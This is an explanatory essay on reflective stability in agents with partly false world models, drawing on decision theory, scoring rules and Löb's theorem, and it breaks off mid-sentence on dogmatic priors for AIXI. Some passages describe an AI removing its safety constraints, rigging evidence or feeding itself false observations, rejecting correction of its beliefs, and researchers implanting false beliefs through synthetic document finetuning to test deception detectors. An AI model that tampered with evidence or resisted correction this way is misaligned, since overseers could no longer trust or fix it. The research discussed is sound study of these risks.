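# Whether an agent can be reflectively stable while its world model is wrong in some domains

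## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to cause. Those expectations can be wrong, though experience often corrects them, or the agent finds and fixes the error itself. Reflective stability is a theoretical notion about what an agent would keep if it were free to rewrite itself. The question is whether an agent can be reflectively stable while part of its picture of the world is false.

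Suppose a robot that fetches goods in a warehouse predicts well how long each aisle takes to drive, how much charge a heavy load uses and when forklifts will cross its path. Its one false belief is that the floor of the north corridor would give way under it and the fall would destroy it. Using the corridor would save half a minute on a delivery, which is worth very little compared with losing the whole machine, so the robot always drives around it. No other vehicle uses the corridor, so the robot never sees one cross safely. Its logs contain no failed predictions, because everything it predicted about the routes it drove came true.

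That description explains what the robot believes and why it never discovers its mistake, but not what it would do if its engineers gave it access to its own code or asked it to specify the next model. It might delete the warning about the corridor, copy it into the next model, or order a test of the floor.

### World models and domains

The robot's forecasts come from its world model, a term researchers use in several ways. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Craik and finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Its own definition covers only the physical world. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives a common core, in which a world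 model predicts the next state from a current state and an action, and an agent uses such predictions to compare its possible actions. The model need not be a separate component. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy, which is a bare rule for turning observations into actions, can count as implicitly containing a world model.

From here on, "world model" means whatever in an agent predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each action it could take. This broad sense covers beliefs about history or chemistry as well as beliefs about floors.

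The Shanghai team's formal framework helps define what it means for such a model to be false. The environment is in some state *s*, which the agent usually sees only in part. When the agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with true probability *P\**(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent works with its own estimate, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and its world model is false wherever *P* and *P\** differ. For the robot, they differ whenever the action is to drive into the north corridor and agree otherwise.

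A domain is a set of situations or questions over which someone judges a world model's accuracy, and the verdict can depend heavily on which set they choose. The robot's model is excellent for the routes it drives, but it contains a serious error when judged over all the routes it could drive. *Agentic World Modeling* offers another measure, the quality of the decisions that a model supports, and by that measure the error about the corridor adds about half a minute to each delivery. So a claim that an agent's world model is accurate is not very informative unless it names the domain.

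### Approving a successor

Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to build a successor or change its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. Reflective consistency is a weaker condition, under which the agent would approve a successor like itself but might also approve a different kind.

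Let *A*(*x*) be the set of designs that an agent of design *x* would approve as its replacement. A property is reflectively consistent if, whenever *x* has it, at least one design in *A*(*x*) has it too. It is reflectively stable if, whenever *x* has it, every design in *A*(*x*) has it too.

The standard illustration uses two agents that make paperclips. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) reaches a threshold, say nine paperclips. It approves of building another satisficer with the same threshold, since that agent would also reach it. For the same reason, it may approve of building a maximiser, which always looks for the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips. Being a satisficer is then reflectively consistent but not stable. A paperclip maximiser expects that a successor that cared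 about anything else would make fewer paperclips, so under ordinary circumstances it approves only of other paperclip maximisers.

The satisficer's half of this illustration is open to dispute. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer has good reason to convert, since a maximiser does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure and converting may be simpler than working out a complicated plan. One of his readers gave an example where converting is the only way to reach the target. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but it can get 10 by refusing them. A satisficer would accept the 9 because that is enough, so its expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold.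 A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so the satisficer rewrites itself as a maximiser before the coin lands.

Armstrong later concluded, in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent. That seems right for the agent in the game show, but it depends on the agent's design. If the agent puts no value on a tenth paperclip, it gains nothing by converting. If it chooses whole strategies in advance instead of one move at a time, it can plan to refuse the 9. The paperclip pair still shows the difference between tolerating successors of one's own kind and insisting on them.

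More recent work uses the term "tiling". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. Their test is whether the agent would prefer to modify its later self, given a particular list of possible modifications. An agent that is indifferent between keeping a property and losing it passes this test but fails Arbital's stricter one. Usage varies even for a single author. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski treats "reflective consistency" as another name for the tiling problem.

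Some agents fail every version of reflective stability. One example is an agent that follows causal decision theory, which tells it to choose by what its action will cause. Demski and colleagues cite the theory's failure in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it forecast the agent would choose. If the agent can rewrite itself before the forecast, it has a reason to become a different kind of agent.

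They also doubt that a desirable property generally tiles in isolation, since the argument that it will persist relies on other features of the agent, and those must persist too. The same presumably goes for undesirable properties, including false beliefs. Whether the robot would pass on its belief about the corridor depends on how it compares designs, what it thinks of its own sensors and what it expects a successor to do. Whether the robot counts as stable also depends on which property one asks about. It could be stable in the way it learns from evidence and still revise every particular belief it has, including the one about the corridor.

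### Why "stable" is not praise

Arbital notes that some readers mistake stability for a merit, and then wish for unstable agents because it seems bad for a paperclip maximiser to remain one. Stability describes what an agent would keep, whether that is a flaw or a safeguard.

People who work on AI safety want stability because it keeps their conclusions about a system true. *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, an online essay, imagines a program that runs a search for exactly 100 steps. Its designer has proved that no malicious program can emerge from the search within 100 steps and take over the system. If more steps give better results, the system has a motive to raise the limit, and once it does, the proof no longer applies. Demski makes a related point in *Seeking Collaborators*, that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting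 it. He therefore wants designers to build safeguards that preserve themselves, even where nobody plans to let the system modify itself.

Reflective stability does not make a system right about anything. The essay on the 100-step search starts from a perfect design, which would have no reason to change itself. A commenter replied that an imperfect agent might also leave itself unchanged because it had wrongly concluded that its design was the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these problems, raises the same worry about minds in general in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks whether most randomly generated minds would still be incorrect after settling into agreement with themselves. He trusts human reflection somewhat more because natural selection would have weeded out brains wholly unsuited to reasoning. He concludes that the point is "to win", not "to be reflectively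 consistent".

### Four properties that look alike

A settled, self-approving agent with a false belief might be called coherent, stubborn or stable. These are different properties, and evidence that an agent has one of them is not evidence that it has the others.

Internal consistency means that an agent's beliefs do not contradict one another and that its probabilities obey the rules of probability. An agent can meet this standard and still hold any of many false pictures of the world. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn nine balls, three red and six white. If the urn's maker chose the proportion of red balls at random, with every proportion equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. If the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, seven of the eleven that remain are red, and the chance is 7/11. Both answers follow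 correctly from the same draws but different starting assumptions. Consistency does rule out some starting assumptions. *What is an anti-Occamian prior*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, questions whether any agent could favour complicated hypotheses over simple ones without limit. If one hypothesis has a probability of 0.01 per cent, at most 9,999 others can be as likely, so beyond some level of complexity every hypothesis must be less likely than that one.

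An agent can be consistent without being accurate. Yudkowsky shows this with a believer who is certain that each day's sunrise depends on a slip drawn from a barrel, that the barrel holds a limited number of slips marked "Yes", and that nobody puts a slip back. Suppose there are 1,000 slips and 500 say "Yes". The believer gives the first sunrise a chance of one half. After a hundred sunrises, the believer gives the next one a chance of 400/900, or about 44 per cent, and it falls further with each sunrise.

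Accuracy is agreement between the world model and the truth over a stated domain. A belief resists correction if it persists despite evidence, argument or further training that ought to change it. An accurate world model need not resist correction. For example, a navigation system might have a correct street map and reload it from the survey office every night, so that if a bridge closes, the map shows it the next morning.

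Resistance to correction also doesn't imply reflective stability. A drone whose altitude table is in read-only memory cannot learn that the table is wrong, but if its owner asked it to specify a replacement, it might well order one with writable memory because it expects such a drone to fly better. The drone's error persists because of its hardware, and the drone would not choose to pass it on. The warehouse robot is internally consistent but wrong about one corridor. Its belief has survived because no evidence has reached it. We can infer little from this about how the belief would fare if evidence did arrive, and even less about what the robot would choose for a successor.

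### By accident and on purpose

The question has two forms. The first is whether an agent could come to hold a lasting false belief that nobody intended, and approve of the design that preserves the belief. The second is whether a developer could deliberately build such an agent, with an error in a chosen domain and sound beliefs elsewhere.

The accidental form matters to people who worry that powerful AI systems will lock in mistakes. They worry most about errors in subjects that have no equivalent of a failed test. A faulty program crashes sooner or later, but people may never observe anything that exposes a faulty view in moral philosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics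 and science. Such a system could be very good in every domain where people check its answers but wrong in one where they can't, and it might then help design its successors.

Interest in the deliberate form comes partly from people who test AI systems. To evaluate a lie detector for language models, they have to know what the model believes, since a lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers implanting the belief by further training the model on generated documents written as though a chosen claim were true, a technique called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). If it worked, researchers might be able to train models that believe false things and also lie about them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to reduce the training needed by using one training run to teach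 a model to accept whatever false facts its instructions contain. The hoped-for uses are faster audits of AI systems and "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a known fault so that they can study it. A developer might also implant a falsehood as a safeguard, such as mistaken ideas about how to make a weapon, although the developer could instead let the system know the truth and train it to refuse.

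A developer who wants a system to behave as though a claim were true does not always need it to believe the claim. An agent acts as if a claim were true when it chooses as it would if the claim were true, while its world model records the claim as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned to pretend that a set of false documents was true but did not come to believe them.

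Both forms assume an agent that can compare designs and choose among them. A trained neural network may never get that choice, so the idea of stability needs some adapting before it applies to one. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* therefore distinguishes alignment that involves reflection from alignment that does not.

The two groups want opposite things from an agent's self-examination. Those who fear locked-in error want a capable agent to find and discard its false beliefs, including any that nobody else has noticed, while those who plant a falsehood as a safeguard need the agent to keep it. If the warehouse's owner had planted the belief about the corridor to keep the robot out, a robot good at finding its own mistakes could undo that safeguard.

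## Why an agent approves of its own false beliefs

Suppose the warehouse's engineers offer to delete the robot's warning about the north corridor. To decide, the robot has to predict what it would do without the warning. It predicts that it would take the corridor to save half a minute and that the floor would give way, so it turns the offer down. The reasoning is valid, but it relies on the only world model the robot has, which contains the mistake.

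A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 and 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. A scoring rule assigns each credence a penalty that depends on whether the claim turns out true or false.

1. An agent judges a proposed change to its beliefs by its present beliefs.
2. It wants its beliefs to be accurate, and it measures accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule.
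3. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others.

The agent will therefore refuse to swap its credences directly for different ones, even if those are closer to the truth.

### Refusing a direct swap

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis examined the circularity in the first premise. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to set one's degrees of belief. Someone who wants the most accurate method has to estimate how accurate each one is, and needs an inductive method to do that. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader has to decide which magazine to trust before using the rankings.

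Lewis calls a method immodest if it estimates that it is at least as accurate as any rival. Anyone who trusts a method that fails this test should switch to one it rates higher, so he describes immodesty as "a necessary condition for stable trust". But immodesty is not evidence that a method is good. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it.

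Lewis studied immodesty in one family of methods, devised by Rudolf Carnap, and did not show that every coherent agent is immodest. These methods estimate how common a kind of thing is by adding an imaginary, evenly divided sample to the real one. A larger imaginary sample makes the method slower to learn. Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis found that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. He remarks in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that one might have guessed they all would be.

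The general claim in the third premise comes from the theory of scoring rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys. One popular rule uses squared error. A credence of *x* earns a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. An agent whose own credence is *p* expects a credence of *x* to cost

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

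The first term on the right does not depend on *x*. The second is zero when *x* equals *p* and positive otherwise. So the agent expects its present credence to score best, and expects any other to score worse by the square of its distance from *p*. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, whatever credence an agent has, the agent expects that credence and no other to score best.

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.9 to a claim that is false.

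| Credence after the change | Penalty the agent expects | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 (no change) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Lowering the agent's credence from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut the actual penalty from 0.81 to 0.01, but the agent expects the change to raise the penalty from 0.09 to 0.73. Between a successor with credence 0.99 and one with credence 0.7, it would choose the first, which is further from the truth but closer to its own credence.

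The argument does not apply to agents with incoherent credences. A theorem in the encyclopedia's survey shows that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better however the world turns out. For example, an agent might give 0.9 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation, which add up to more than 1. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers its total penalty from 0.10 to 0.08 if the claim is true, and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it is false. This agent has a reason to change its mind without new evidence, although the change does little to help it find the truth.

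The second premise is more open to dispute, because not every way of measuring accuracy is strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the agent at 0.9 would expect a penalty of 0.18 for staying there and 0.10 for moving to 1, so it would become certain. Ben Levinstein pointed out that propriety can also fail when the importance of being right about a claim depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose an agent cares nine times as much about accuracy if the claim is false. Starting at 0.9, it expects to do best at 0.5. Once at 0.5, it prefers 0.1, and then something lower still. Its credence would fall in this way even if the claim were true.

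James Joyce argued that a measure of accuracy is not legitimate unless it is strictly proper. If it is not, there is some coherent credence whose holder would not expect it to be uniquely best, and so could rationally move away from it. But Joyce held that every coherent credence is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

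An agent that cares about deliveries and not about accuracy for its own sake reaches much the same conclusion for a different reason. It expects to make the best decisions by acting on its own credences, because it uses those credences to judge which decisions are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Levinstein, building on results by Mark Schervish, derived a class of strictly proper scoring rules from this idea by valuing a credence for the practical decisions it leads to. Caring about avoiding damage is enough for the robot to refuse the engineers' offer, even without a scoring rule.

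### Accepting a test

A coherent agent that refuses to let others change its beliefs directly may still welcome evidence that could change them, and so can still learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof by Leonard Savage.

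Let *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on be the hypotheses the agent considers, and let *u*ᵢⱼ be the utility of act *j* if hypothesis *Hᵢ* is true. Without the experiment, the agent picks one act and can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ *P*(*Hᵢ*)*u*ᵢⱼ.

With the experiment, it can pick a different act for each possible result *Eₖ*, so it can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ *P*(*Hᵢ*)*P*(*Eₖ* | *Hᵢ*)*u*ᵢⱼ.

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because an agent that can choose a separate act for each result can also choose the same act every time. The two are equal only if a single act would be best whatever the result.

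The same holds for accuracy. The agent that gives 0.9 to a false claim would accept a free test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, because it expects the test to lower its penalty. It expects the test to support the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which would raise its credence to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. With probability 0.26 the test goes against the claim and its credence falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Its expected penalty is about 0.075 if it takes the test, compared with 0.09 if it doesn't.

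The claim is in fact false, so the test will probably go against it. Three independent results against it would lower the agent's credence to about 0.12. The agent would not let anyone set its credence to 0.1, but it will make most of that change itself as the results come in, and it will approve of each update.

It is harder for a test to have practical value. Suppose that losing the robot would be 10,000 times as bad as saving half a minute is good, and that the robot's credence in the collapse is 0.9. It would use the corridor only if that credence fell below about one in 10,000, which would take nine such tests in a row indicating that the floor is sound. A single test could not change the robot's route, so it has no value for the deliveries, and the robot has reason to skip it if it takes any time or effort. Nine tests together would be worth having if they took none. An agent can therefore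 be open to correction in principle and still decline each small piece of evidence that takes any effort to get.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and will update by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising credences when one learns something for certain. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence. But Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that agents which give extra weight to bad outcomes are not always required to investigate, even when investigating is free, and are sometimes required not to. An agent would also have grounds to refuse a test if it expected the test to confuse it or suspected the engineers of rigging the result.

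### What the agent keeps

An agent's prior is the set of credences it starts from. Conditionalisation then sets the new credence in a claim *X*, after the agent learns *E*, to

*P*(*X* | *E*) = *P*(*X* and *E*)/*P*(*E*).

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, when accuracy is measured by a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent that knows which results it might see expects to be most accurate if it plans to conditionalise on whichever one it gets. So the agent approves of its updating rule as well as its credences.

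The prior and the updating rule together are therefore reflectively stable, while the credence of 0.9 is only their result so far. The agent would reject a successor whose credence had been set to 0.1 by hand, but would approve one that starts with the same prior, updates by the same rule and reaches 0.1 after enough tests.

The agent may even accept a new credence without seeing the evidence behind it. Suppose it believes that a floor is unsound and is sure that a surveyor knows whether this is true. If the engineers offer to set its credence to zero, it refuses, but it accepts if they offer to set it to whatever the surveyor believes, because it expects no penalty. The surveyor believes that the floor is sound, so both offers would have the same effect. The agent refuses the first because it knows what its new credence would be and thinks that credence is wrong.

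This changes when the agent's credence in *X* is 1. Then *P*(*X* and *E*) equals *P*(*E*) for every *E*, so the formula gives 1 again after any evidence to which the agent had assigned a positive probability. If the agent had assigned the evidence a probability of zero, the formula gives 0/0 and does not determine a new credence. Ten contrary results in a row from the 80 per cent test would lower a credence of 0.999999 to below one half, but no number of results would lower a credence of 1. The agent already expects a penalty of zero, so it expects no benefit from the test, and its false belief is as stable as its prior.

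Some methods of learning lead to certainty on far too little evidence. The immodest method that Lewis found is sometimes the one that uses no imaginary sample and takes the proportions in the real sample at face value. Someone who used it and had seen only one floor panel, which gave way, would be certain that any other given panel would do the same. Lewis thought this so unreasonable that he preferred to give up the measure of accuracy that led to it. On that evidence, the method is also the only one in its family that passes its own test, so passing that test doesn't show that a method is reasonable.

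### Priors compared with goals

Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* uses this term for a feature of an agent that can take several values, each of which the agent would choose to keep if it had it. His main example is goals. If someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he refuses it because he can foresee the killings and does not want them. A paperclip maximiser similarly keeps its goal because it can foresee that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

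Yudkowsky contrasts these with faults that we could expect a self-improving system to repair without special effort, such as trouble with general relativity, weakness at poker or a tendency to crash on seeing a picture of a dolphin. He includes a specific mistaken belief about gravity among them. As a system gets better at understanding the world, it will find that such a belief makes bad predictions, and it will want to predict well whatever its goals are. A paperclip maximiser won't correct its goal in the same way, because no measurement could show it that paperclips are the wrong thing to want.

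According to Yudkowsky, a bad prior is like a bad goal in that it doesn't repair itself, even if other false beliefs do. A Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior, or an updated version of it. The believer from the previous section, who thinks that each sunrise uses up a slip from a barrel, would design a successor with the same belief, and more evidence would make both agents' predictions worse.

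Whether an agent corrects a false belief depends on its prior and the evidence it encounters. If the prior gives the truth some probability, the agent will tend to correct the belief when evidence favouring the truth arrives. If the prior rules the truth out, the agent protects the belief as firmly as it protects its goals. The agent may also never encounter the evidence that would expose its mistake.

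In the discussion on Arbital, one reader agrees that these features will not fix themselves but thinks that designers need not get them right at the start. They could build a system that wants to defer to human judgement, and it would then replace its provisional prior with the one that people would endorse on reflection. This resembles the agent that accepts whatever the surveyor believes. Someone replies that such a system still has to predict what people would endorse, and the same mistake can affect that prediction. In the example given, the designer has never heard of Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money from an agent by claiming that an astronomically large reward or harm depends on it. The system behaves well in training but falls for the trick once it is powerful enough to consider such claims. The first reader remains unpersuaded. Deference does at least give an agent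 a way to correct a false prior without relying on evidence about the world, provided that the agent's own beliefs support deferring.

### A theory that proves its own inconsistency

So far the agent has been sure of its own reasoning and wrong only about the world. In an example from mathematical logic, only one of these conditions holds.

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. One can therefore add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. If the enlarged theory, *T*, did contain a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, then *T* is consistent but false.

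No calculation will expose the falsehood. The new axiom means that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction, but for each particular number, *T* correctly proves that it does not. An agent that reasons in *T* can also get every other finite calculation right, such as a company's accounts, because Peano arithmetic already proves the right answer and *T* could not also prove a wrong one without contradicting itself.

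The agent has no confidence in its own reasoning, so this is a weaker example of a lasting false belief than it looks. *T* proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and that any contradiction in Peano arithmetic is also a contradiction in *T*, so *T* proves that *T* is inconsistent. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the agent must conclude that *T* contains a proof of every sentence, including one that says it is safe to drive through a wall. A successor that acts on whatever it can prove in *T* might, as far as the agent can tell, find that proof. Switching the successor to plain Peano arithmetic doesn't help, because the agent thinks that theory is inconsistent too.

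*T* implies that a bad proof exists but puts no limit on its length. For any given length, the agent could in principle check every proof up to that length and confirm that none gives a wrong answer to a finite calculation. It could still approve a successor that uses only those proofs, and only for those calculations. The false axiom can therefore survive in a line of successors restricted in this way, but not in one where each agent lets the next reason without limits.

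It would be wrong to blame all of this on the false axiom, because true theories have a milder form of the problem. Löb's theorem says that if a theory of this kind can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. Writing □*P* for "*P* is provable", this is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

An agent might want to prove that every sentence its own theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if it could prove this for every sentence, it could also prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent agent can therefore prove this only for sentences it can already prove. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic cannot prove that its theory is sound, and the agent that uses *T* can even prove that its theory is unsound.

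A useful successor is more capable than the agent that builds it, so the agent can't predict each of its actions and has to trust it on general grounds, much as someone plans a driving route without planning each step. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this Vingean reflection and describes two ways it can fail. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts the results of its own reasoning, it runs into Löb's theorem and becomes inconsistent. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it can put off a task forever, because it is always confident that a later self will do it. As of 2019, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

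Löb's theorem can also produce a persistent mistake about the world. In an example from the same survey, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the five pays more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let *P* be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If *P* is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning and prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove *P*, so it takes the five.

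Demski and Garrabrant stress that further learning or thought does not remove the error. The theorem only needs the agent to search for long enough, so extra time to think helps cause the error. *P* is logically true, but it is wrong as a forecast of what would happen if the agent took the ten, which is the kind of forecast a world model is for. Like the robot, the agent never takes the option it is wrong about. But the robot would learn something by trying the corridor, whereas this agent's proof holds only because it does not take the ten.

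### Agents with a motive to stay wrong

Everything so far assumes that the agent wants true beliefs, or wants things in the world that true beliefs help it get. Some agents instead have goals that refer to their own inputs or model, and they may prefer to leave a mistake uncorrected.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. An agent that wants only a high reward signal can use the box to feed itself that signal and ignore the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar conflict inside a single agent, where one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes too capable relative to the first, it may try to fool the first.

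This motive gives the goal-seeking part a reason to rig evidence, but not necessarily to block honest evidence. Suppose it wants the belief-forming part to have a high credence that the warehouse is fully stocked, and that this credence is now 0.9. The honest 80 per cent test would raise it to about 0.97 with probability 0.74 and lower it to about 0.69 with probability 0.26, for an average of 0.9. The goal-seeking part expects neither to gain nor to lose from the test, so it has no reason to block it. But if it can rig the test to come out in favour each time, and the belief-forming part still treats the results as honest, the credence rises to 0.97 and then to 0.99, even if the shelves are empty. A goal-seeking part that minded a fall in credence more than it valued an equal rise would also have a reason to refuse the honest test.

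Demski and Garrabrant credit the standard remedy to Daniel Dewey. Designers can have the agent use its current reward system to evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan, instead of telling it to get a high output from that system. The untampered system then evaluates any plan to tamper with it, and gives the plan no credit for raising the system's later output. Such an agent cares about what happens in the warehouse, so a false belief about the stock is a handicap to it.

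The online essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* uses the same idea to reach a less comfortable result. It considers an agent that plans by searching its world model for actions with high predicted reward. The model wrongly predicts that certain forbidden acts will lead to a disastrous end state, and the training process does not correct this error. The agent has plenty of data about itself, and some part of the agent represents the fact that its model differs from the world on this point.

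When the agent considers correcting its model, it predicts that its corrected self would commit forbidden acts. It evaluates that future with its current model, in which those acts end in disaster, so it rejects the correction. The same check that stops an agent from tampering with its rewards also stops it from correcting its beliefs in this case. The essay concludes that it may be possible, though very challenging, to build "reflexively stable" agents with rich world models that do not match reality well outside some domains.

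In this example, one part of the agent represents the truth, while the part that evaluates plans keeps using the false prediction. The planner in effect gives the prediction a credence of 1, because nothing the rest of the agent learns is allowed to change it. An agent that conditionalised all its beliefs on what it learned would correct the error. The stability therefore depends on the barrier between the two parts, and a designer who wanted to preserve a chosen falsehood would have to maintain that barrier. One reader of the essay doubted that the barrier could hold indefinitely. The model has to predict the world much better than people do without matching it exactly, so the designer probably can't keep improving the model without limit and still rely on the mistake.

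## False models that evidence does not correct

An agent can be willing to learn from any evidence it sees and still keep a false belief forever. Sometimes its own choices prevent it from seeing the evidence, as with the robot that never drives into the north corridor. In other cases it sees the evidence every day, but none of the hypotheses it considers is true, so it can only fit the evidence to a false one.

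### An agent that never looks

Simpler payoffs than those in the last section show how much patience would help the robot. A trip by the usual route has a payoff of 1. A trip through the north corridor would actually have a payoff of 2, but the robot has a credence of 0.9 that the corridor is harmful and 0.1 that it is safe. The robot would learn which is true by crossing once.

Suppose that the harm is a single loss. On a bad crossing the robot scores −10 instead of 1, and afterwards it goes back to its usual route. Let *N* be the discounted number of trips ahead, counting the trial crossing as the first. If the robot values each trip at *δ* times the one before, then

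*N* = 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*).

If the corridor is safe, the robot gains 1 on every trip, which comes to *N*. If the corridor is harmful, the robot loses 11 once. By its own estimate, a trial is worth making when

0.1 × *N* > 0.9 × 11, or *N* > 99.

A robot that values each trip at 98 per cent of the one before has an *N* of 50 and never tries the corridor. At 99.5 per cent, *N* is 200, so the robot tries the corridor on its first trip, finds that the floor holds and uses that route from then on.

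Now suppose that the harm is permanent destruction, after which the robot earns 0 for ever. Keeping to the usual route is worth *N*. Trying the corridor is worth

0.1 × 2*N* + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2*N*.

This is less than *N* for every *N*, so the robot won't try the corridor however patient it is. A longer future increases the value of the discovery and the loss from a collapse by the same factor. The robot would cross only if its credence in the collapse were below one half, or if the corridor yielded more than ten times as much as the usual route.

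Time does not change the robot's mind either. "The floor is sound" and "the floor would give way" predict the same things about the usual route, so a trip along it is not evidence for one over the other. After a million trips, the robot's credence that the floor would give way is still 0.9.

Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s as bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), which a gambler can learn about only by paying to play. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) credit that literature with showing that optimal choices can leave an agent with incorrect beliefs if experiments are costly.

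### Self-confirming and self-fulfilling beliefs

The robot is in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which an agent's beliefs correctly predict the results of the actions it takes but may be wrong about the actions it does not take. Pierpaolo Battigalli developed the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993, for players who never see what their opponents would have done in situations that did not arise. For a single agent there are two conditions:

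1. Each action the agent takes is best according to its own beliefs.
2. For every action *a* that it takes, every hypothesis *h* that it still thinks possible and every outcome *y*, *P*(*y* | *a*, *h*) = *P\**(*y* | *a*), where *P\** is the true probability.

An agent can meet the second condition without being certain of anything. The robot still gives some credence to both hypotheses about the floor, and both are right about every route it drives. An agent can also meet the conditions while doing poorly, as the robot does when it earns 1 per trip but could earn 2.

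A self-fulfilling belief differs from a self-confirming error because acting on it makes it true. Suppose the robot wrongly believed that pallets were blocking the south aisle. It would stay away, and the warehouse staff might notice that the aisle was unused and start stacking pallets there. If the robot checked a month later, it would find that its belief was correct. Staying out of the north corridor does not weaken the floor, so the belief about the corridor remains false and a single crossing would refute it. Getting the agent to act differently once can therefore correct a self-confirming error, but a self-fulfilling belief may already have become true by then.

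### A prior that makes every experiment look fatal

An agent that considers many more hypotheses than the robot's two might avoid this problem. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length *ℓ* a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so shorter programs count for more, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI may explore in order to learn, since it values future reward, and that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment.

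A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For an agent that only predicts, this choice changes the bounds on its errors by at most a constant. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee. They could construct, for almost any fixed way of behaving, a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI never departs from that behaviour. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the construction goes roughly as follows.

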